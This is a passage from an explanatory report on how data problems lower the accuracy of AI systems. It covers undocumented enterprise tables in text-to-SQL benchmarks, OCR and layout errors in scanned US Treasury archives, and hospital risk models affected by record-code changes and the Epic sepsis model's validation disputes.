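2. Connect rooms to classes. The room table identifies a room in a column called FCLT_ROOM_KEY, and the course catalogue records the same thing as MEET_PLACE. Database designers can declare such a link, but nobody declared this one, so the model has to notice that the two columns contain matching values.
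3. Work out which column identifies the building. The room table has no building names, only a column called FCLT_BUILDING_KEY.
4. Look up the key in another table, BUILDINGS, which lists the Ray and Maria Stata Center under number 32. The condition in the query then becomes FCLT_BUILDING_KEY = 32.
5. Write the query, which in the reference version runs to more than 100 lines, with six joins and three levels of nesting.

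A newcomer would struggle with these tables even if every value in them were correct. People who work at the university know that the Stata building is number 32, so nobody needed to put that in the room table. Wenz, Treutwein and colleagues (2026), in *RUBICON*, call the wider problem "schema rot", in which table names become opaque and overlapping or duplicate tables accumulate. They add that models have rarely seen private data of this kind in training.

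*BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) also reports that about 15% of the warehouse's entries are empty, while the databases in Spider and BIRD have almost no gaps. BEAVER doesn't measure how these gaps affect results, unlike RADAR, which damaged its tables on purpose.

### How much of the gap is missing context

Step 5 would be hard even in a perfectly documented database. To find out how much the other steps matter, Chen and colleagues put the answers to those steps into the prompt. Supplying the right tables, joins and columns raised ReFoRCE's average accuracy over the seven models from 9.5% to 18.9%. Adding the internal facts, such as the building's number, and a plan for splitting the question into parts raised it to 25.9%. With GPT-5.2, the full set of hints raised accuracy from 10.8% to 30.1%.

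GPT-5.2 failed on 89.2% of the questions without hints, and hints lowered that by only 19.3 points, or about a fifth of the failures. But if the hints never turned a right answer into a wrong one, GPT-5.2 failed without them on nearly two thirds of the questions it could answer with them. Missing context therefore greatly reduces the number of questions the system can answer, but it still fails on most questions when the context is supplied.

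The hints are also an imperfect stand-in for context. A plan for splitting up a question makes the question easier to solve, so counting its effect as context overstates the role of context. On the other hand, models didn't always use the hints they received. Among 275 wrong queries written with hints, 35.2% of the errors still involved the wrong tables, columns or joins, and another 46.8% involved the structure of the query, such as grouping records at the wrong level.

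ReFoRCE's scores on BEAVER's synthetic queries depended heavily on difficulty. It averaged 32.0% on simple queries that needed internal knowledge and 5.4% on complex queries that needed it. Complex queries that didn't need it averaged 7.2%, so internal knowledge made little difference when the query was complex. The overall average of 9.5% implies that only about one synthetic query in eight was simple. A company whose staff mostly ask simple questions should expect better than 10%, though 32% is still far below the scores on BIRD. The dataset can't show the effect of the untidy tables alone, because it has no simple queries that need no internal knowledge.

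*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating internal knowledge. It has 1,066 questions about one enterprise's treasury, finance, staff and other affairs. There are only 35 tables across 15 groups of databases, so finding the right table is a small part of the job. The hard part is applying rules such as how the company defines revenue or when its financial year begins. Liao and colleagues supplied these rules either in a document of several thousand tokens or as short extracts that experts had picked for each question. On a sample of 212 questions, they compared Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human experts.

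| Information supplied | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and table structure | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| With the long document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| With the short extracts | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The extracts removed about three quarters of the experts' failures but only about 15% of the agent's. Missing knowledge was therefore the main obstacle for the experts, while the agent had the rule and still failed to turn it into a correct query, most often when the query was long. An analysis of 982 failures by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max, found that 54.6% came from wrong filters, such as a missing condition or a wrong code.

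The drop from 80% or 90% on public benchmarks to 10% on BEAVER reflects both messy company data, such as undocumented tables and internal codes, and harder queries. The data problems may well be the largest factor for simple questions, but for the long analytical queries that dominate BEAVER and EntSQL, the difficulty of the query itself matters at least as much.

### Queries that run and return wrong answers

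A wrong query is much less harmful if the user can tell that it is wrong. The database returns an error message if a model invents a column name, but the user gets a plausible number if the model chooses a real but unsuitable column.

In *ESQ-Bench*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) counted both kinds of failure. They built six artificial databases for Oracle, a database system common in large companies. Two have 10 tables each, two have about 50 and two have more than 165. The larger ones imitate databases that have been migrated repeatedly. Most column names in the largest are abbreviations, fewer than half of the links between tables are declared, and customers appear under several names, such as CLIENT, PARTY and COUNTERPARTY.

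In June 2026 Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-4o 550 questions about these databases, once with the question alone and once with a description of the tables. Their counts give these totals:

| Result | Question alone | With table descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran and matched the reference | 239 | 307 |
| Ran and did not match | 75 | 182 |
| No query, or an error message | 236 | 61 |

With the descriptions, 68 more answers were right. But silent wrong answers more than doubled, because many queries that would have failed with an error now ran and returned something wrong. A team that monitored only error messages would have seen failures fall by three quarters, but missed that the share of wrong answers among queries that ran rose from 24% to 37%.

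The share of queries that run can rise while accuracy falls. With descriptions, 85.1% of queries ran on the medium-sized databases and 88.5% on the largest, but the share of those queries that returned correct results fell from 60.3% to 57.2%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 357 of the 550 questions correctly, but a quarter of its queries that ran were wrong. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) tests a system that learns the structure of a database from past queries. On 209 BEAVER questions, 95.7% of its queries ran, compared with 60.8% for a simpler system, but an AI judge preferred its answer on only 45.5% of the questions and the simpler system's on 34.0%.

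ESQ-Bench also reports a "silent divergence" rate, which classes between 92% and 99% of GPT-4o's correct answers as divergent. The automatic version of this measure flags practically any correct result whose query is worded differently from the reference, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, so the rate shouldn't be read as a share of wrong answers. Their stricter check on four specially designed questions found no actual divergence.

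Monitoring can use error messages to detect a broken connection or a renamed table, but not to measure accuracy. Outcome labels are scarce here too, because an analyst would have to work out the answer independently to know that a sales figure was wrong, and people use such a system to avoid that work. Asking another language model to check each query helps only to a degree. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) reports that the best models detected errors with an accuracy of about 75% on NL2SQL-Bugs, a 2025 benchmark of faulty queries. To know how often its system is right, an organisation needs a set of questions about its own data whose answers are already known.

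### Building a baseline benchmark from query logs

Most organisations already have the queries for such a set, because their databases log what analysts have written over the years, but they don't have the questions the analysts were trying to answer. BenchPress, a tool by researchers at MIT and other institutions, derives the question from the query.

The organisation uploads its logs and a description of its tables. For each query in the logs, the tool retrieves the tables involved and similar queries that people have already described, and it splits long queries into parts. A language model writes four candidate descriptions in ordinary language. An expert picks one, corrects it and can add facts the model lacked, such as that "J-term" means a one-month term in January. These facts go into later prompts, so the expert doesn't have to explain them twice. The finished descriptions serve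 as questions and, paired with their queries, can test any text-to-SQL system.

Wenz and colleagues tested BenchPress with 18 people, who each described the same 30 queries from BEAVER and BIRD. One group used BenchPress, one used an ordinary chatbot, and one worked by hand. On the BEAVER queries, the descriptions were 86.1% accurate with BenchPress, 66.2% with the chatbot and 60.1% by hand. The work took an average of about 16 minutes with BenchPress or the chatbot and 102 minutes by hand. With so few people in each group, the size of BenchPress's accuracy advantage over the chatbot is uncertain.

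Even at 86.1%, roughly one description in seven misstates its query. Uncaught errors would lower a good system's score, much as wrong test labels did for Kreek and Apostolova's classifiers. At least two graduate students and two database administrators examined each BEAVER question, and only questions that a majority approved stayed in. A company that can't spare four people could still catch some mistakes by having a second person read each question.

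Old queries can also be impossible to run again, as most were in a test at Amazon. Gwimm and Eisenach started with about 100,000 logged query profiles. They kept those from one business area, discarded old versions of the same query, and required each query to have run successfully within the past three years. A language model wrote questions for the 5,176 that remained. For most of these, either the test system had no access to the tables or the query depended on earlier data that nobody could reconstruct. Gwimm and Eisenach therefore measured execution accuracy on only 102 queries and otherwise compared the structure of the generated queries with that of the originals.

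An organisation can avoid this by storing a copy of the relevant tables with the questions. Because the copy stays the same, any change in the score on it must come from the text-to-SQL system. Running the same questions on the live database then shows the effect of a migration. If the reference query stops working or returns an implausible result, the tables have changed and someone needs to update the benchmark. If the reference query still works but the model's query no longer matches it, the model has probably failed to handle the new structure.

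Repeating the same questions also makes small changes easier to interpret. Suppose a model answers a 200-question benchmark before and after a migration, and the second time it gets 12 more questions wrong but corrects 2 earlier mistakes. Accuracy has fallen by only 5 percentage points, but a reviewer can check whether the 12 new failures involve the same table.

A benchmark built from logs probably still makes a system look better than it will be in use. The logs contain questions that analysts knew how to answer, and annotators who write them out usually make every condition explicit, as BEAVER's guidelines required. But a sales manager who asks for "sales by region" doesn't say whether she means the customer's region or the store's.

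### Writing down what the tables mean

A semantic layer settles such questions in advance by recording what each measure means, which table to use for it, how the tables connect and which odd conventions the data follow. It can be a plain document that goes into the model's prompt, or a program that turns a request for a defined measure into SQL.

In April 2026 Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the plain document. They work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, so they had an interest in the result. They used 100 questions about a public retail database of 25 tables, and later dropped one question because its reference query ran out of memory. Each of three models answered every question twice, once with the table structure alone and once with an added document of about 2,200 tokens that an analyst had written by hand.

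| Model | Table structure only | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

Each model answered the same questions with and without the document, so the gains of 17 to 23 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The document made a larger difference than the choice of model, though a test of 99 questions could have missed differences of around 5 points between models. With the document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 30 questions it had previously got wrong, but it also got 8 wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

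The document prevented silent failures, in which the query is valid SQL and only someone who knows the data can see what is wrong with it. The inventory table contains a snapshot of the stock for every day. Without the document, models often added up the snapshots and got totals about a thousand times too high. The sales data end in 2009, so a query for "last quarter" that counted back from today's date found nothing. A promotion code of 1 means "no discount", much as a 0 can stand for an unknown income, and a model without this information will count undiscounted sales as promotions.

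The test may overstate what a company would gain. Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included questions that depend on such conventions, and the analyst knew the dataset, although not the final questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own, but it did so in both conditions, so any favouritism should largely cancel out of the comparison. The result is in the same direction as EntSQL's, where Claude Code's accuracy on the full set of questions rose from 6.8% to 15.9% with the long documents, in which the model had to find the rule for itself, and to 21.4% with the short, relevant extracts.

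About 31% of the answers were still wrong with the document, and a user would have no easy way to tell which. A semantic layer in program form may help here, because it can reject a request for a measure that nobody has defined. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2026 test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which systems with a semantic layer typically failed by refusing to answer, while those that wrote SQL directly confidently gave wrong numbers. An organisation can count refusals every day without knowing the correct answers, and each refusal shows a definition that someone could add.

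## Questions put to scanned archives: errors that enter before the model reads

The databases in these tests stored numbers as numbers, but a scanned archive stores each page as a picture, which software has to turn into text before anyone can search it. Any mistake in that conversion becomes part of the data, and a language model reading the text usually has no sign that the printed figure was different. On a benchmark of US Treasury documents, better text files raised the accuracy of AI agents by 6 to 20 percentage points.

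### From paper to answer

A typical system works in five steps:

1. A scanner makes an image of each page.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the shapes in the image into letters and digits.
3. Layout parsing works out which text is a heading and which row and column each figure belongs in.
4. Retrieval searches the resulting text for passages that bear on the question.
5. A language model reads those passages and writes an answer.

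Programs that carry out steps 2 and 3 are known as parsers.

One of the easier questions in OfficeQA, a benchmark from the software company Databricks, asks what the United States spent on national defence in the calendar year 1940. To answer it, one adds up the monthly figures in a table. Here is a smaller, invented table of the same kind, in millions of dollars:

| | Defence | Interest | Other | Total |
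|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 310 | 60 | 330 | 700 |
| November | 402 | 35 | 343 | 780 |
| December | 508 | 212 | 300 | 1,020 |
| Quarter | 1,220 | 307 | 973 | 2,500 |

Suppose a speck on the paper makes the OCR program read 508 as 608, a mistake that Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* gives as an example. Layout parsing puts the 608 in the correct cell. Retrieval looks for words such as "defence", so the wrong digit doesn't affect it. The model adds the three months correctly and answers 1,320, which is 8% too high, although every step after OCR worked properly.

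An error in a word affects a different step, retrieval. If OCR garbles the heading "Defence", a keyword search may miss the table, and the model may use an older bulletin with preliminary figures. A layout error can make the answer wrong even when every character is right. If the headings shift one column to the right, "Defence" appears above the interest figures and the model answers 307. Databricks saw such column shifts while developing the benchmark.

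### Treasury bulletins as raw and parsed files

OfficeQA uses about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The issues before 1996 are scans. Many files came with searchable text, but Databricks removed it because it was inaccurate and would have interfered with the test.

People wrote the questions by hand while reading the bulletins, often with several rounds of review. Databricks then tried to remove every question that a model could answer from memory or a web search. One such question required a statistical test on wartime bond rates, which a model had memorized. That left 246 questions. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the hardest 133, which at least one of two leading agents had answered incorrectly even with well-parsed files.

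An answer normally counts only if it is exactly right. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) points out that other benchmarks are more lenient: MMLongBench-Doc accepts decimal answers within 1%, and DocVQA gives partial credit for similar strings of characters. Reading 508 as 503 would change the quarter's defence total by 0.4%, so a 1% tolerance would hide the error.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave agents from three companies the same questions under two conditions. In one, the agents had the original PDF files and a set of OCR programs. In the other, they had text that Databricks' parser had already extracted.

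| Model running the agent | Original files | Parsed files | Net gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 29.3% | 15 |

The average score rose from 34.1% to 46.6%, a relative gain of 37%. (The paper's abstract gives 16.1%, which doesn't match these scores.) Since the questions and agents were the same, the difference suggests that the input format caused an estimated 32% of GPT-5.4's failures, 14% of Gemini's and 12% of Claude's. Claude's gain of 8 questions could be partly luck.

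The estimate is probably too low in one respect, because the parsed files also contain errors. One parsed table of spending from 1940 to 1943 had two wrong monthly figures, and the parsed files left out charts. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues put the failure rate from parsing errors with the original files at 40–50%, well above what the parsed files recovered. On the other hand, the agents chose their own OCR tools, and GPT-5.4 mostly ran a free program page by page, so some of its 20-point gain may reflect that choice more than the condition of the scans.

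The choice of parser matters. In a separate test with one custom agent and three models, average accuracy was 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with unstructured.io. Databricks sells the top-scoring parser, so it had an interest in the result. A higher price did not mean higher accuracy here, since unstructured.io cost $2,670 for the whole archive and Databricks' parser cost $178.

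Better parsing helps partly by making the right page easier to find. When the agents received the exact pages they needed, Gemini's gain from parsed text shrank from 11 points to 7.5, and GPT-5.4's from 20 to about 11.

Many of these questions would be hard even with a perfect parser. Given the right pages in parsed form, the best agent still reached only 66.9%, and most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula. Three annotators who had helped write the benchmark got 51.1% right on 30 questions from the full set, with the exact pages in front of them. They could read the pages, but they often picked a figure that differed subtly from the one in the question, such as total public debt instead of total interest-bearing public debt.

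### Older documents and newer models

As everyone tunes their systems for a benchmark, it gradually becomes a worse measure of how those systems handle unfamiliar documents. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a new version of the OfficeQA Pro benchmark, with 90 questions about roughly 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. The oldest pages contain fold-out tables, the long s (as in "Treaſury") and "do." as an abbreviation for "ditto". One question asks what John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793. To answer it, an agent has to find the right page, understand that "do." repeats the entry above, and leave out the payments from earlier in the year.

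AI agents wrote the questions from the documents, and other agents tried to solve them independently. Human reviewers checked the surviving questions and kept only those with an unambiguous answer. The average question needs evidence from 6.7 documents.

Five models running in their makers' standard agents averaged 26.0%. The same models gained 24 points on average in Genie, Databricks' own agent, which works from pre-parsed documents. In a separate comparison of four models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), the average rose from 37.5% in the standard agents to 52.8% in Genie. The best Genie configuration reached 60%. These gains are a less reliable measure of the format's effect than the earlier ones, because Genie changes the agent as well as the files. Claude Fable 5's costs do point to parsing, though. In its standard agent, the model kept trying to parse large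 numbers of documents, at an average cost of $37.36 per attempt, and moving it to Genie cut the cost to about a ninth.

Scores from different publications are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reaches 50% accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, with 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. A rise in accuracy from 36.1% to 50% would mean only 22% fewer errors, so the 46% must come from another comparison. *Muted Distillation* (2026) runs its OfficeQA agent on ready-made text files, which tests searching and calculation but not reading scans.

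### Wrong content and untidy formatting

Every parser in the OfficeQA tests made several kinds of error at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, separated two of these kinds. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines steps 4 and 5, in which a system retrieves passages and a language model answers from them. Their benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions and 8,561 page images from textbooks, contracts, newspapers and other documents, along with hand-corrected text for the pages.

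Zhang and colleagues produced what they call semantic noise by adding blur, shadows, creases and specks to the page images and running three OCR systems on them. The resulting text has wrong characters and wrongly built tables. They produced formatting noise by adding or changing markup in the correct text, such as bold marks, line breaks and extra table lines, while keeping the content the same. A shifted column therefore counts as semantic noise, although in everyday language it is a formatting problem.

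| | Semantic noise | Formatting noise |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Nearly 50% worse for most search methods | Up to 12.7% worse |
| Answers when the model has the right page | Nearly 50% worse for most models | Up to 9.1% worse |

The figures for semantic noise come from the most severe level, where it affected the evidence for more than 60% of the questions. Formatting noise mainly hurt performance on questions about tables, formulas and charts, and hardly affected performance on those about plain text.

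The retrieval result partly measures damage to the text. Zhang and colleagues scored retrieval by how much of the correct evidence appeared in the retrieved passages, so a search that found the right page still lost points if it returned garbled figures.

Ordinary OCR, without added damage, lowered scores less. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, the whole system scored 36.1 out of 100 with perfect text and 31.1 with the best OCR system in the main comparison, a drop of 14%. The low score with perfect text is probably due in large part to the answering models, which were small models from 2024.

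Edit distance, which developers often use to judge OCR, can be misleading. It measures how many character changes are needed to turn the output into the correct text, relative to length. The parser Marker had a worse edit distance than MinerU (0.28 against 0.24) but a better retrieval score (56.6 against 50.1). A wrong digit in a defence figure counts as only one change on a long page, while a harmless difference in how two programs write a table can add hundreds.

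The effect of formatting also depends on the model. Microsoft's Azure OCR had the best edit distance. With its output, the small model Qwen2-7B scored 33.8 and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 24.0, though the two scored almost the same on perfect text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Azure's formatting tags caused Llama's lower score. An organisation that replaces either its parser or its model therefore needs to test the new combination.

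### Warning signs that need no correct answer

Some failures are obvious, as when Databricks tried Google's file search tool and about 30% of the files failed to load. More often, parsers fail without reporting an error. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) compared three ways of parsing business documents. All three always returned well-formed output and reported nothing missing. They preserved similar shares of the required text, between 61% and 67%, so counting words would not have revealed that only one still recorded which requirements the author had singled out.

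Many OCR programs report a confidence score for each character or word. Faded ink and crooked scans tend to produce low scores, so an organisation can send low-scoring text to a person for checking. But if a speck makes a 5 look like a clean 6, the program may give the 6 a high score. Text that the program skipped gets no score, and a digit's score doesn't measure whether the digit is in the right column.

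Comparing sums with printed totals catches some of these errors. With 608 in the invented table, December's row adds up to 1,120 instead of the printed 1,020, and the defence column to 1,320 instead of 1,220. Both sums are 100 too high, which points to the cell where the row and column cross and suggests its correct value. If the parser swaps December's defence and interest figures, the row still adds up but both columns fail. If the headings slip, every sum is still correct, so the check misses the error. Many tables have no totals, and sums of rounded figures often differ from the printed total by a unit or two. Allowing for that difference avoids false alarms but lets small misreadings through.

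A second parser can check headings as well as figures. If two parsers each independently misread one figure in 100, both would be wrong about only one in 10,000. In practice, the same speck can cause both to misread a figure. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) tested two parsers with 975 questions whose answers both had extracted correctly from clean pages. Structural damage then reduced the number of correct answers with both parsers, for all three models used to answer the questions. Agreement between parsers is therefore weaker evidence on badly damaged pages, where it would be most useful. The comparison also has to ignore differences in markup, or it will flag nearly every table.

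Asking the model again is a poor substitute for these checks, because it reads the same 608 from the same text file each time. None of the checks can detect an outdated figure. To answer one question about government debt, an agent used figures from the June 2010 bulletin, but the Treasury had revised them by September. The answer was wrong by $21 million, or 0.01%, even though the agent may have read every digit correctly.

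The checks suit both kinds of review. In record-level review, a clerk can compare a suspicious cell with the page image in seconds. In model-level review, the organisation can track the share of tables whose totals fail the check and compare it with a baseline from hand-checked pages. A sudden rise after a software update would suggest that the parser is at fault. A batch of older documents could produce the same rise, so the baseline needs pages from each period of the archive.

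### Reading the page image directly

Many current models accept images, so a developer can skip OCR and layout parsing and give the model the page itself. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tried this with the exact pages needed for each question and no agent tools or web search:

| Model | Page images | Parsed text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.4% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.1% | 53.4% |

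All three did better with text than with images, although Gemini answered only three more questions correctly. Gemini did much better with the images than its agent did with PDFs of the same pages and a set of OCR tools (39.1%). For some models, then, looking at the page is already better than using poor OCR, but not as good as using a strong parser.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with VisRAG, a system that both retrieves and reads pages as images. It scored 40.2, about the same as the best OCR-based system in that comparison (40.6) and below the 46.8 for perfect text. It was clearly better on charts, which parsers often drop, and worse on plain text, especially on dense newspaper pages.

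Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. The website Agentpedia reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 57.9% on a vision-based run of OfficeQA Pro, but this is weak evidence because the figure is secondhand and lacks details of the setup. Databricks still lists misread documents among the common failures on the new version, which it tested with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better still.

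Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language ability of vision models helps them read old and distorted pages. That makes sense for words, since anyone who knows English can guess the missing letter in "Trea_ury". It helps much less with a smudged 508, because 608 is an equally plausible amount to spend on defence. If the model goes straight from the image to an answer, there is also no extracted table whose sums software can check. A developer can restore that check by having the model write out the table first.

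## Hospital risk scores: a new record system, a vendor's benchmark and a stable counterexample

In a hospital, every number can reach a model correctly and still be useless to it because the record system has filed it under a new code. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record software in 2008, and models that had learned to predict deaths from the old codes became much worse at it. When researchers matched the old codes to the new ones by hand, most of the loss usually disappeared.

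### One heart rate under two codes

The Boston records are MIMIC-III, a well-known public dataset on about 38,600 adults in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. To protect patients, its publishers shifted each person's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Most researchers therefore mixed all the years, trained a model on some patients and tested it on others. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to see the true years, so they could train on earlier patients and test on later ones, as a hospital has to.

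They used 21,877 first stays in intensive care, each at least 36 hours long. The models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and, as a separate task, whether the stay would last more than three days. The main inputs were hourly averages of 181 laboratory results and vital signs. Each came with the time since its last measurement and a flag for whether staff had measured it that hour.

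The old system, CareVue, filed heart rate under code 211, and the new one, MetaVision, files it under 220045. Suppose a patient's heart is beating 130 times a minute at 3 a.m. The model receives the following:

| Input | Under CareVue | Under MetaVision |
|---|---|---|
| Code 211 | 130 | Not measured |
| Code 220045 | Not measured | 130 |
| Both codes grouped as "heart rate" | 130 | 130 |

A model trained on CareVue records has learned how the number under 211 relates to the risk of death, but it has learned nothing about 220045 because that column was empty for every patient in its training data. After the switch, it has no usable heart rate for anyone, and it loses the other vital signs and laboratory results on the same day. The flags do not help, since they now indicate that staff measured nothing for 24 hours, which would almost never be true of a patient in intensive care.

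Nestor and colleagues used clinical knowledge to sort the 181 codes into 68 concepts, convert the values to common units and average them. "Heart rate" combines codes 211 and 220045. "Glucose" combines, among others, MetaVision's separate codes for finger-stick, serum and whole-blood tests. For each test year, they retrained four kinds of model on all the earlier years. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC for predicting deaths between 2003, the first test year, and any later year.

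| Model | Raw codes | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that handles gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Grouping the codes prevented about four fifths of the random forest's loss. For length of stay, it cut that model's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03. The switch destroyed no information, so the loss that grouping prevented came from a mismatch between the training records and the new ones. The remaining loss may include the effects of real changes in patients and care. The LSTM still lost 0.13, so grouping doesn't fully fix the problem for every model.

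Retraining alone worked slowly because most of the available training records still had the old codes in the first years after the switch. Only the GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. An automatic method that grouped codes by their written descriptions helped two of the four models somewhat. The manual grouping worked better, but it fits only this database, so another hospital would have to make its own.

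The usual test on mixed years would have hidden most of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues tested the random forest on raw codes, its AUROC was 0.82 with the years shuffled but averaged 0.76 on future years. Shuffling puts records from both systems into the training data, so the model can learn both sets of codes, which isn't possible on the day a hospital switches. With clinical concepts, the AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

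### A vendor's figure and a hospital's own

Many hospitals buy ready-made risk scores, and at first their only benchmark is the vendor's. Sepsis is a life-threatening, organ-damaging reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

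Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, including Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores there for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. They reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. Set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Doctors and nurses would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly.

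Wong, Otles and colleagues found a difference between two benchmarks, which the vendor and the hospital had measured in different ways and on different patients. The Michigan data cover less than a year and can't show a decline over time, but some later accounts treat the gap as one. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, write that the model's performance fell as practice changed and that it identified only 7% of sepsis cases. The 7% refers to the 183 patients whom the model caught and clinicians had not treated in time.

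### Why the two figures differ

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so anyone who evaluates a sepsis model has to choose a definition. Epic's developers counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis. The Michigan team used public-health surveillance criteria together with diagnosis codes, which had to be supported by signs of inflammation and organ damage. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that billing differs between hospitals and departments. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

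A later paper, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured performance. It compares one set of scores from the second version of Epic's model, covering 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, with three common definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The model and patients were the same throughout, so the 0.09 difference came from the definition alone. The gap at Michigan was larger, at 0.13 to 0.20.

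The timing of the records also matters. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders blood tests, a nurse gives antibiotics at 3 p.m., and the patient meets the formal definition at 5 p.m. If the score jumps at 2:15 because of the new orders, an evaluation counts this as almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, and its developers had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician acted.

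In 2024 researchers at Michigan tested how much the model depended on such clues. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients received treatments or tests. Dutta and colleagues report that the study's AUROC was 0.62 at first and 0.47 for predictions made before treatment began. The model and the hospital were the same in both calculations, so the drop is strong evidence that timing affected the result. It doesn't show how much of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results came from timing, because the 2021 evaluation changed both the definition and the timing.

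A third difference is the mix of patients. Another study followed the model's first version through more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, and Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several other illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results by hospital. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% had it. The hospitals in between fit the pattern less closely, with an AUROC of 0.70 at one where 8.2% had sepsis and 0.60 at one where 6.5% did.

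AUROC depends on the patient mix because it compares pairs of patients. A patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis, so each such patient adds easy pairs. At Mass General Brigham, about two thirds of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters and 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital could therefore raise its AUROC by including all its patients, even if its warnings were no better.

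The patient mix is the only difference between the patients themselves. Billing codes and the timing of entries depend on how records are kept, and they affected both the benchmark and the model.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, a company spokesperson argued that the model is meant to find patients clinicians might otherwise miss and would probably have found 183 of them at Michigan. The spokesperson also said that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and that their low alert threshold produced more false positives. The spokesperson added that customers can see the full formula.

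The objection about the threshold applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced the false positives but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The 183 patients are a better argument, because earlier treatment might have saved some of them. Finding each one took about 38 flagged hospitalizations, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the alerts improve care. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. But the study compared periods before and after the change and identified patients by billing codes, so part of the improvement may have come from the hospital detecting milder cases.

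The point about tuning is harder to judge. In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses decision trees, is trained on the Sepsis-3 definition and can be tuned to each hospital's past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the locally tuned model on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For the comparison, they set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

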